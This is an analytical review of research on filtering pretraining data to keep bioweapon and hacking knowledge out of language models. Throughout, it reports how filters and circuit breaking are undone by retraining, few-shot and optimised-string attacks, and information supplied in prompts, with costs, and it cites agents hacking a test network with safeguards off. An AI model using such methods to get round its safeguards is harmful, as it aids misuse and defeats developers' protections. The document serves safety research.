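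This is a problem for a small team, which can rarely afford to train a model for each classifier it considers. A cheaper improvement would be to test the classifiers on real pages from the collection, labelled by a person or a large model. EleutherAI partly did this by adding Llama-labelled web pages to its test documents. Neither experiment showed that such a test predicts what a model learns, but it would at least avoid one likely cause of Anthropic's misleading test result.

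### What EleutherAI's filtered models knew

EleutherAI trained each model on 500 billion tokens of English web pages, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Half of the midtraining data was web text, and the rest was material such as scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and worked instructions. EleutherAI included more science than usual to raise the unfiltered model's score on WMDP, so that there would be something for the filter to remove. Once that model answered about half of the questions correctly, EleutherAI stopped improving it and spent the rest of its money on filtering experiments. A $476,000 contract for computing power covered all the pretraining runs.

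The two main filters differ only in midtraining. The strict filter deletes every document with two listed terms, which removes 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The mild filter deletes the same pretraining documents but keeps the flagged midtraining documents that the classifier clears, so it removes only 4.96% of the midtraining documents.

WMDP is a poor test unless researchers clean it up first. Each question offers four answers, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three published models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw the answers without the questions. EleutherAI therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, and kept the other 868. It also built a harder version of 1,076 questions, in which the model sees each answer separately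 and its choice is the one to which it assigns the highest probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | WMDP, all questions | WMDP, guessable questions removed | WMDP, answers judged separately | MMLU, a general knowledge test | Average of MMLU and three other general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strict filter | 39.9 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
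| Mild filter | 41.2 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

These scores overstate what the models know, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, so k = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%. By this measure, the unfiltered model knew about 24% of the answers to the 868 questions, and the model with the mild filter knew about 12%. On the harder version, the share fell from 15% to about 2%. The formula ignores partial knowledge, such as ruling out two of the answers, but it gives a fairer idea of the change than the raw scores do.

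EleutherAI describes its best results as close to random chance, which is true only of the harder version. When the models could compare the four answers, they still scored about nine points above chance. This improvement is consistent with EleutherAI's suspicion that models pick up general tricks for multiple-choice questions. To check whether the filtered model was simply less used to the format, EleutherAI further trained both the filtered and the unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents on other subjects. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

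The filters reduced ordinary ability only slightly. The strict filter lowered the score on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, by 1.7 points, and the mild filter barely changed it. The mild filter's higher average comes mostly from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. EleutherAI published only one model for each setting, so the higher average may be due to chance. When EleutherAI tested harmless biology separately, it left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP. A filter of this kind should do the most damage in those subjects, so a developer with customers in medicine would need to test them itself.

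EleutherAI also tried using the classifier in both stages, and in pretraining only. Scores on the 868 questions were between 34% and 37% for all four combinations. A company worried about losing good text could probably start with one of the milder versions and keep most of the effect, although one run per combination is too few to rank them reliably.

### Attacks on the filtered models

EleutherAI compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining. It trains a model to scramble its internal calculations when it processes a forbidden subject. Without any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did better when the model judged each answer separately. Circuit breaking better resisted an attack that put 16 example questions and answers in the prompt, while filtering was better on average against a string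 of characters that a program had optimised to draw out correct answers.

Retraining is the more serious attack on an open-weight model, since anyone can download the parameters and change them. EleutherAI trained its models further on the dangerous WMDP papers for 10,000 small parameter updates, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of the same training. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text also defeated circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The longest attack in the earlier studies that EleutherAI listed used 3,000 updates, and most used far fewer.

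EleutherAI calls this resistance, not robustness, because it does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost perhaps a hundred dollars to rent, and an attacker who can run 10,000 steps can easily run more. EleutherAI hopes good data will be harder to get than computing time. WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and when EleutherAI attacked with 80,000 of the documents its own filter had removed, the models learned less than they did from the WMDP papers. But the WMDP papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so the cost lies in selecting them, and a classifier like the one in the filter could also help an attacker do that. EleutherAI published its filtering code but withheld the removed documents.

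Developers can also actively suppress a subject during pretraining, which *DETER* found made retraining harder than filtering alone did. With a model of a billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model on the subject.

The public claims went further than the results. In the University of Oxford's announcement, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, a co-author says that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The filtered models did gain dangerous knowledge from that training, though less than the unfiltered model had. The announcement also says that the filter removed "only the relevant materials", while EleutherAI's own paper says that the filters probably have high false-positive rates. A safety team that repeats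 the announcement's claim to its managers will probably have to correct it when somebody reads a sample of the deleted documents.

Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of WMDP papers. The filtered models scored close to chance when they answered from memory, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt contained the summary. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the summary, but that protection disappeared when EleutherAI also retrained the model. None of the combinations of defenses EleutherAI tested withstood retraining and a supplied summary together. A company that keeps its model private could let vetted scientists use the model with the removed material by giving only them access to a database of it.

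EleutherAI also tested whether teaching a model false information would strengthen the filter. It had Claude rewrite the dangerous papers in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and the other with the content replaced by garbled school biology. Mixing these documents into midtraining produced no convincing improvement. The models often scored higher on tests of dangerous knowledge than models trained with filtering alone, perhaps because even false biology text made them better at guessing. EleutherAI suspects that rewriting papers one at a time did not give the models a consistent set of false beliefs, and that carefully designed documents might work better.

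Filters meant to change a model's conduct have a weaker record. EleutherAI tested two models of 1.7 billion parameters from another research group, one trained on ordinary text and one on text without toxic and harmful passages. Without any attack, the filtered model never complied with harmful requests. After reading examples of compliance in the prompt, however, it scored 0.85 on a measure of harmful compliance, compared with 0.67 for the unfiltered model. Retraining undid both models' safeguards to about the same degree. EleutherAI's explanation is that giving useful instructions for a weapon takes precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training text, but being rude or agreeing to a bad request does not. If this is right, deleting documents is a reasonable way to remove knowledge but a poor way to remove a tendency, which makes it less promising against misalignment than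 against misuse.

### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues trained their pairs of filtered and unfiltered models at what they call a medium size. They tried many thresholds and picked 0.939 for the main result. (It cannot be compared with EleutherAI's 0.0105, because the two classifiers assign scores differently.) At this threshold, the model's accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. To compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, they calculate:

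(accuracy with filter − 25%) ÷ (accuracy without filter − 25%)

Here, 5.8 ÷ 8.7 is 0.67, which gives the 33% reduction in their summary. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. After correcting for guessing, the share of answers the model knew fell from about 12% to about 8%. The calculation divides one small difference by another, so it is sensitive to error. If the two accuracies lie at opposite ends of their margins of error, the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. The choice of threshold may also make the result look slightly better than it is, because the researchers appear to have selected it after seeing how each candidate performed on these tests.

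Filtering had only a slight effect on ordinary ability. Chen and colleagues tested prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and questions on chemistry and biology. At the chosen threshold, none of the scores dropped significantly. The mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. When the filter was too aggressive, chemistry and biology scores fell most, as one would expect because they are close to the removed subjects.

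They did not test whether further training restores the lost knowledge, and they list this as future work. This gap matters less for a company like Anthropic, which does not publish its models' parameters, than for a developer of open-weight models.

### Why the two results differ in size

On the full WMDP test, EleutherAI's mild filter lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, four times the drop at Anthropic. Most of the difference arises because EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored about 28 points above chance and Anthropic's only about 9, which left Anthropic's filter much less to remove. As a share of accuracy above chance, the reductions are closer, at 42% for EleutherAI and 33% for Anthropic. EleutherAI's reduction rises to 51% on the questions without guessable answers and to 84% on the harder version, so it varies more between tests than it differs from Anthropic's.

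Other differences may explain the rest. EleutherAI was willing to delete one document in twelve from its pretraining text, most of them harmless if the estimate above is right, while Chen and colleagues looked for a threshold that left ordinary abilities intact. EleutherAI's filter covered only biology, while Anthropic's had to recognise four kinds of weapon. EleutherAI also built its word list from the same collection of papers that WMDP's makers had used to write the questions, so its filter was especially good at finding text that would help with that test. Nobody has run the two filters on the same collection, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes.

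The overlap between filter and test would be a problem for any team that copied the method. WMDP measures factual knowledge related to bioweapons, and EleutherAI says that it does not directly measure whether a model could help somebody make one. That might also depend on interpreting images, correcting a failed experiment or carrying out a long series of steps with software tools. A model could lose many of the facts and remain useful to a person who already has them. It could also do badly on the test because the filter removed the facts being tested, yet keep other dangerous knowledge that the test doesn't cover. As a precaution, specialists who have not seen the word list could write a separate set of questions from other sources. The team would have to pay the specialists or borrow questions from a government institute.

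## Removing words instead of documents, and whether filtering holds up as models grow

Deleting a whole document is wasteful when only a few sentences are about the unwanted subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Stanford University and the independent researcher Alec Radford, describes a filter that works on single tokens. Short passages can teach a model a lot. For example, GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, learned some basic French from brief quotations in documents that were otherwise in English.

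Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in. The forget domain included symptoms, treatments, drugs, virology and human physiology. The retain domain was everything else, including biology, which is the hardest part to preserve because it overlaps with medicine. They trained on a collection of educational web pages, and only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but about half of the tokens in those documents were not medical and would be lost if the documents were deleted.

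### Labelling single words

People can label documents fairly quickly, but nobody had a large collection of text with a label on each word. Rathi and Radford produced one with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The autoencoder breaks those numbers down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as pharmaceutical research.

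They took a published autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 model. One Claude model wrote a description of each feature, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. Discarding unreliable descriptions left 600 medical features. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were far more active on it than usual (four standard deviations above average). They then extended the label to any neighbouring token on which a medical feature was active at all, repeating this until no more tokens qualified. This lets the whole phrase "insert the catheter" count as medical, not only its last word.

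Running the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model over a whole pretraining collection would take about as much computation as running the 8-billion-parameter judge in the worked example above. Rathi and Radford therefore labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the labels. It uses two language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because the words after "virus" may show whether it refers to a disease or a computer program. With models of 224 million parameters, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages. ModernBERT-Large, which EleutherAI used for its document classifier, has 395 million parameters and scored 0.812 on the same task. If each of the two models has 224 million parameters, the filtering formula implies that running the classifier over the whole collection would take about 0.15% of the computation needed to train a 100-billion-parameter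 model.

A team with no experience of sparse autoencoders could skip them. Rathi and Radford also had Claude label whole sentences or documents and gave each token the label of the text around it. Classifiers trained on these cruder labels made only slightly worse filters. In another test, a strong classifier trained on the labels of a much weaker one did better than the weaker one at classifying tokens but worse at classifying documents. This matters for a team that cannot pay specialists, since it will probably have to start from poor labels.

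### Masking and removal

The developer can use the labels for loss masking or removal. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical word, but the training program ignores the model's error in predicting it, so the model isn't trained to produce that word. With removal, the program also replaces the word with a placeholder. Masking leaves sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about a medical word by using it to predict the words that follow. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

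Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters with 3% to 50% of the text removed. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Outside medicine, they scored about as well as an unfiltered model, apart from a slight loss in biology with token filtering. When the models answered common health questions in prose, one gave bullying and social media as causes of botulism, a form of food poisoning. Token filtering made these answers ten or twenty times less likely to be correct (the paper gives both figures).

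A company would not want its chatbot to give such answers, so it would need to train the model to decline questions on the removed subject. Earlier research on toxic text suggested this might be difficult, because models that had seen less of it were worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Masking did slightly worse than no filter. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

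A proposed explanation for why refusal was easy to teach is that the model only had to distinguish words it had practised from words it had not. Judging whether familiar words are toxic in context is harder. Consistent with this, small models trained with token filtering were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could teach a filtered model to refuse the whole removed subject but would struggle to set different rules for different parts of it.

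Rathi and Radford expect token filtering to also work on text that might encourage misalignment, but they did not test this. EleutherAI's evidence that filtering removes facts better than it removes tendencies is a reason to doubt that it will.

### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

The paper's best-known result is that filtering caused a "7000× compute slowdown" on medicine. This compares a filtered model with a weaker unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford calculated it as follows:

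1. They trained unfiltered models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with more text for the larger ones, and recorded each model's error in predicting medical articles. The error falls along a predictable curve as training compute grows.
2. They trained a filtered model using an amount of compute C_f and recorded its error on the same articles.
3. On the unfiltered curve, they found C_b, the compute at which an unfiltered model makes the same error.
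4. The slowdown is C_f ÷ C_b.

For the largest model, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. In this series, compute grows with the square of model size, because larger models also train on proportionally more text, so that unfiltered model would have about 22 million parameters. The smallest unfiltered model in the series had 61 million and used about 1/890 of the largest model's compute. The 7,000 figure therefore appears to be extrapolated well beyond the measured models. The figure for document filtering is more reliable because it lies within the measured range.

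The slowdown also grows with model size, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that the unfiltered error falls as a × C^(−α) and the filtered error as b × C^(−β), where C is compute and a, b, α and β are constants. Setting the two errors equal gives:

slowdown = (b ÷ a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

In the experiments β was smaller than α, so extra compute improved medical knowledge more slowly in the filtered models. The exponent of C is then positive, and the slowdown keeps growing as long as both curves keep their shape. Rathi and Radford say this might not last, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from material in the prompt. Filtering would then become less effective again at some larger model size.

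Rathi and Radford also tested how hard it is to undo the filter, which the slowdown does not measure. They retrained the models on medical articles until they matched the unfiltered model, and compared the results with RMU, which works on a finished model in much the same way as circuit breaking. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. By this measure token removal is about nine times better than document filtering, whereas the slowdown figures suggest a factor of more than 200. The slowdown also depends on how well a model predicts medical wording, which token filtering keeps it from practising. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this favours masking, which is why they added the exams and the health questions.

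### Wrong labels and late starts

Wrong labels weaken the filter considerably. When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, the first few errors did the most harm. Even their best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. A team with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a very low threshold for removal, because large enough models can still learn the other subjects from what remains. But this lowers performance on all subjects, and the pretraining team would probably object.

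The filter also has to start early. When masking began 40% of the way through training, it was about a tenth as effective by the slowdown measure. A safety team that gets permission to filter only halfway through a run has therefore lost most of the benefit.

### Evidence from protein models

A small team has to test on small models, so it needs to know how the results change with model size. The most direct evidence on how hard it is to undo a filter comes from protein language models, which train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which can help people make medicines but might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

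Developers usually publish these models' parameters, and some rely on filtering as a safeguard. Evo 2's developers trained it on DNA but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins and found that this made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. Other researchers improved some of Evo 2's missing abilities by retraining it on viral genomes, but they had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

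Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, compared filtered and unfiltered models of another design, ESM-2. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect people, and their widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

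The effect grew with model size, as it had for Rathi and Radford. The researchers measured how well each model's predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when a filter removed all viral proteins from the training data. The gains for other proteins were almost identical with and without the filter. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, so the averages may not apply to every kind of virus. The researchers also trained only one model for each setting.

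They then retrained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Even in the most expensive case, the largest model recovered after 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, which they priced at $47 to $79. Larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining compute to recover, rising from about 0.1% at 150 million parameters to between 0.25% and 0.45% at 3 billion, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. If the cost kept growing in proportion to size, a protein model of 100 billion parameters would cost roughly $1,500 to $2,700 to restore, which would not stop a determined attacker. This leaves out the work of finding suitable data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

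Maiwald and colleagues point out that Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend, with larger models needing a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover. Much of the disagreement may come from how much text the models were trained on. Maiwald's team trained every model on the same amount, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Larger models also got more text in *DETER*, where undoing a document filter took 0.13 million tokens at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at about 1 billion. The pretraining text grew ninefold between those sizes, so the share fell. The two studies that disagree also covered different subjects, proteins and medical articles, and nobody has run both designs on one subject.

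For a safety team, the absolute cost of undoing a filter matters more than the relative cost, because an attacker pays for tokens and chip time. The evidence is fairly consistent that filters remove more capability from larger models, though all of it comes from models far smaller than commercial ones. The evidence that filters also become much harder to undo as models grow is weaker.

### Whether filtering gets more expensive

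Developers already filter heavily for quality, discarding spam, repetition and badly written pages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether this still helps when a developer has plenty of compute. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept from about half of the text down to about 2%. Small models did better on filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better without any filter if they trained on the sample enough times. Adding documents with their words in random order also eventually helped a 330-million-parameter model.

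For the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl that the researchers considered, they project that training on unfiltered text would outperform training on filtered text only at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest recent pretraining runs. They still expect quality filtering to matter when compute is the bottleneck. Their tests did not measure dangerous knowledge, so the paper is not evidence against safety filters.

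If a large model can benefit even from junk, it presumably loses something when a safety filter deletes well-written scientific text. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this loss by drawing replacement documents from a larger pool, which a developer can do only while it has spare text. A weapons filter should still harm the model much less than a quality filter, because it removes a few per cent of a collection rather than most of it. But the text it removes is unusually informative about biology and chemistry, so the loss would be mainly in those subjects. Token filtering should be more attractive to a developer that is short of text, because it keeps the harmless parts of each document.

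The cost of running the classifier might fall. If a developer trained on everything, the safety team would no longer have to score a raw collection several times larger than the final one. If the model also went over the text four times, the classifier would still need to read it only once, so its share of the compute would drop to a quarter of what it would be with a single pass.

Models that can learn from shuffled words might also learn from the fragments of dangerous text that a filter leaves behind. Mohri and colleagues did not test this, but Rathi and Radford raise a similar worry about very large models.

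### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Two other approaches use the hazardous text during training instead of deleting it. One is selective gradient masking (SGTM), which *Beyond Data Filtering* uses to confine dangerous knowledge to a reserved set of parameters. When the model trains on text labelled as dangerous, only those parameters can change.

The experiments tested ways to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. One comparison filter deleted only biology articles, and a stricter one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. For any given loss of general knowledge, SGTM made the model worse at biology than either filter did. SGTM probably tolerates wrong labels better because, once its reserved parameters specialise in biology, the model also uses them heavily to predict unlabelled biology text, so they absorb much of what it learns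 from that text.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several subjects. They added four small modules to a model with 800 million parameters, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Training on virology text always updated the virology module but updated the shared parameters only about half the time. Switching off a module removes most of the model's knowledge of its subject. A developer could therefore train once and offer a version with virology to vetted laboratories and one without it to everyone else, whereas filtering would require a separate training run for each version.

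The modules' results closely matched those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap in the removed subjects widened with size. Retraining restored the missing knowledge about as easily as in filtered models, so the modules offer no extra protection against retraining. When part of the dangerous text lacked labels, the modules removed far more knowledge than filtering did.

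### Training against the removed text

The suppression method in *DETER*, by Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi of the Swiss university EPFL, uses part of the removed text as a negative example through gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training adjustment and makes the correct next token less likely. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text, and after every 50 ordinary training steps took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. If each such step takes as much compute as an ordinary one, the run needs about 2% more compute.

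They also used medicine as the stand-in and measured how many tokens of medical articles an attacker needed to lower each model's error on such articles to the unfiltered model's level.

| Method | Tokens needed, 113-million-parameter model | Tokens needed, 1.03-billion-parameter model | Change in error on ordinary text, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million | −0.02 |
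| Token removal | 0.16 million | 0.23 million | +0.06 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million | +0.06 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | +0.01 |

Suppression's advantage over filtering alone is twentyfold at the larger size but threefold at the smaller. Yet 2.09 million tokens is only a few hundred scientific papers, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. In a longer attack, the suppressed model's advantage over the token-filtered one on medical questions disappeared by the end. Glarou and Jaggi trained one model per setting and did not compare their method with SGTM. They suggest combining suppression with token filtering, which nobody has tried.

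The method is also easy to get wrong. When ordinary training and suppression shared one set of running statistics on recent adjustments, a 113-million-parameter model's error on biology text rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 when each had its own set. Error on ordinary text hardly changed, so a team that checked only the overall average error would have missed the loss of biology knowledge.

### Whether ten people could use these methods

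A small team could repeat most of these experiments. The largest suppression run used five A100 chips, which are older than the H100, and Rathi and Radford's largest models used eight H200s. Pretraining a model of about 1 billion parameters at this scale takes roughly 1/180 of the operations that EleutherAI needed for each of its models. Even with 0.3% of a company's compute, the team could compare all the methods on a harmless subject and repeat the runs to check whether the results were due to chance.

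Using these methods in the company's main training run is harder. Loss masking needs a label for each token and a training program that uses the labels, though developers often have code for this already, because supervised fine-tuning commonly ignores prediction errors on the user's side of a conversation. Loss masking is probably the most complicated method that a team with little authority could persuade others to accept. Selective gradient masking, removable modules and suppression need larger changes to the training program, and the pretraining team would probably agree to them only if it wanted the result for its own reasons. Removable modules are the most likely to meet that condition, because they would let the company sell a biology model to approved customers without paying for a second training run.

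## What filtering leaves open: retraining by users, information supplied later, and hacking skill

Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, has become less confident in filtering since the paper appeared in August 2025. In a post in autumn 2026, he wrote that filtering alone does not make an open-weight model safe, because an attacker can retrain the model on the missing subject or supply the missing information in the prompt. EleutherAI had already found that none of the defences it tested withstood both attacks together. O'Brien now thinks the paper was too optimistic. He and his co-authors mostly set out to show what filtering can do, and he believes they should have worked harder to show how an attacker can get round it.

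### What an agent adds to a search tool

One of his reasons concerns a footnote from 2025, in which he and his co-authors argued that if an attacker can connect a model to a search tool, the model probably offers little extra help, because the attacker could use the tool directly. This is plausible for a chatbot that finds and summarises a paper. It saves its user some reading, and whether it already knew the subject hardly matters.

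An agent also gives an attacker labour, whereas a search engine supplies only information. The agent can look up a method, write and run a program that applies it, find out why the program failed and try again for hours without supervision. Filtering doesn't remove this advantage, because an agent that lacks some facts can search for them as part of the task. O'Brien gives the example of his own research, where he can program yet gets "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. He says that in 2025 he gave too much weight to the chatbots of the time.

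His experience is good evidence about programming but weak evidence about weapons. Someone trying to make a pathogen would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, which an agent could advise on but not provide. The footnote is most clearly wrong about hacking, which an agent can do entirely on a computer.

O'Brien thinks a robust solution would stop an open-weight model from learning the dangerous subject, and from reasoning about it when the information is in the prompt. He believes this requires new science, and that applying known techniques on a larger scale won't be enough. Aggressive filtering may work for a time, but he doesn't expect it to keep working as models improve, so he urges open-weight developers to invest in tamper resistance now. A safety team of ten could hardly do that research, but it could use the results if others produced them.

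One reader thought the worry was misplaced, arguing that companies that advertise filtering tend to publish a weak model under the name of a strong one to gain a reputation for openness, so it matters little what they filtered. O'Brien replied that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, had advertised filtering for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and he found it hard to call that model inconsequential. The reader agreed about the model Moonshot was demonstrating but expected the published weights to belong to a weaker one.

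Moonshot has since published the weights. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reported that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on more than 17,500 of real users' work sessions. Those sessions may have run on Moonshot's servers, so the ranking does not show whether the published weights are the same model.

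Another reader asked which companies treat filtering as a robust solution, having seen little from open-weight developers about filtering. O'Brien named only Moonshot. A third reader wrote that they had been pessimistic about filtering and were now more optimistic. At a hearing with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2026, Sarah Edwards, a British member of parliament, made an argument that also supports filtering. She asked why developers need to train models on everything, when a model for the public sector might have only very specific tasks. A developer of narrow models could delete whole subjects without losing much, but the leading companies sell general-purpose models, and their customers include biologists and programmers.

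### Why Anthropic did not rely on filtering

Anthropic considered filtering as a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards there, explained the decision on X earlier in 2026. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do in those fields. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei thought that a filter wide enough to work would remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. He also expected the problem to grow as models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic had tried filtering data of that kind too, but he wrote that it "wasn't enough assurance against misuse". The company prefers its Constitutional Classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

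A commenter said that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons text from Claude Opus 4's training data to try to keep the model below the company's threshold for stricter safeguards, but could not show conclusively that this had worked.

O'Brien asked how far dangerous ability had fallen compared with ability in neighbouring science, how carefully Anthropic had built the filter, and whether it had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on similar subjects. He also asked whether the company had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Without answers, Wei's account is good evidence of what a well-resourced company decided but weaker evidence of what filtering can achieve. It need not contradict the encouraging paper by Chen and colleagues, who also worked at Anthropic, because the drop they measured could be promising to a researcher but far too small for someone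 deciding whether a model is safe to release.

Another commenter imagined a filter that removes all the dangerous knowledge, harms nothing else and resists every kind of retraining. A model with web access could still look the subject up and reason about what it found. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the model not to look the subject up, or else monitor it, and a developer that could do either reliably would not need the filter.

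This argument is persuasive only if the company keeps control of its model, because users of an open-weight model can switch off any monitor and train away refusals. The developer of a closed model might still want the filter in case the monitor fails. But a company that spends little on safety is unlikely to pay for a second layer of protection if the filter also makes the model worse at chemistry.

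For closed models, O'Brien suggested training on filtered data and then making two versions. The general public would get one with only standard post-training. Only registered users, such as biologists, would get the other, which would also be trained on the removed documents before post-training. The plan relies on the fact that further training can restore filtered knowledge, which is also why filtering is insufficient for open-weight models.

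### Whether a model could work out what the filter removed

Retraining and web searches supply the missing information from outside. When EleutherAI announced its results, one commenter suggested that a model might work out the information itself. A filter removes documents about a weapon but leaves the physics and chemistry behind it. People once worked out the weapon from that science, so a model that reasons well enough could do the same, especially if a user described the desired effect without naming the weapon. The developer could prevent this only by removing the general science or the reasoning ability, and either would ruin the model. The commenter conceded that language models may never be able to work out a weapon this way, because it resembles invention, which they had been bad at. Another commenter suggested that a model could not be very intelligent if filtering so easily kept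 it from learning something.

Some evidence supports part of this argument. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that language models are surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from pieces of information in their training text. The paper still lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from text that has passed a filter.

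In the filtering experiments, larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones than smaller models did, which suggests that larger models are not better at working out the removed subject for themselves. But these models had at most a few billion parameters, too few for anyone to expect them to do so. None of the experiments tested whether a filtered model that was good at reasoning could work out the subject.

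The best evidence that models can make dangerous discoveries comes from hacking. AISI tested agents on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in, and gave them a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

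The test has limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than intended. The models had presumably read a lot about hacking during training, so the result shows that they can extend knowledge they already have, not that they could recover knowledge a filter had removed.

Software is also the easiest place to make such discoveries, because an agent can test an idea in seconds and learn from the failure. In biology, much of the knowledge a weapon maker needs comes from laboratory results that nobody could derive by reasoning alone, and an agent on a computer cannot run the experiments. So a strong reasoner could probably rebuild hacking skill more easily than weapons biology, but both parts of that comparison are conjecture until someone tests a capable filtered model.

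### Why hacking is harder to remove than weapons biology

Most people who use a chatbot never need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, so a developer can leave it out of the training data without disappointing many customers. But code is one of the main things these companies sell, and it makes up a large part of the training text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training data for Beam, the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, published in November 2026. Code accounted for 35% of the 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens, and science, technology and mathematics for another 24%.

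Programmers learn to make their software secure from the same vulnerability reports, descriptions of common attack methods and material on hacking tools that some advocates of filtering would delete. These advocates expect hacking text to be narrow and easy to recognise. But repairing a flaw and exploiting it both begin with reading the code, working out what it does with unexpected input and making the program fail. The public record of a repair also describes what was wrong. Other cases are harder still, such as the source code of the networking parts of an operating system, which attackers study and ordinary engineers have to maintain.

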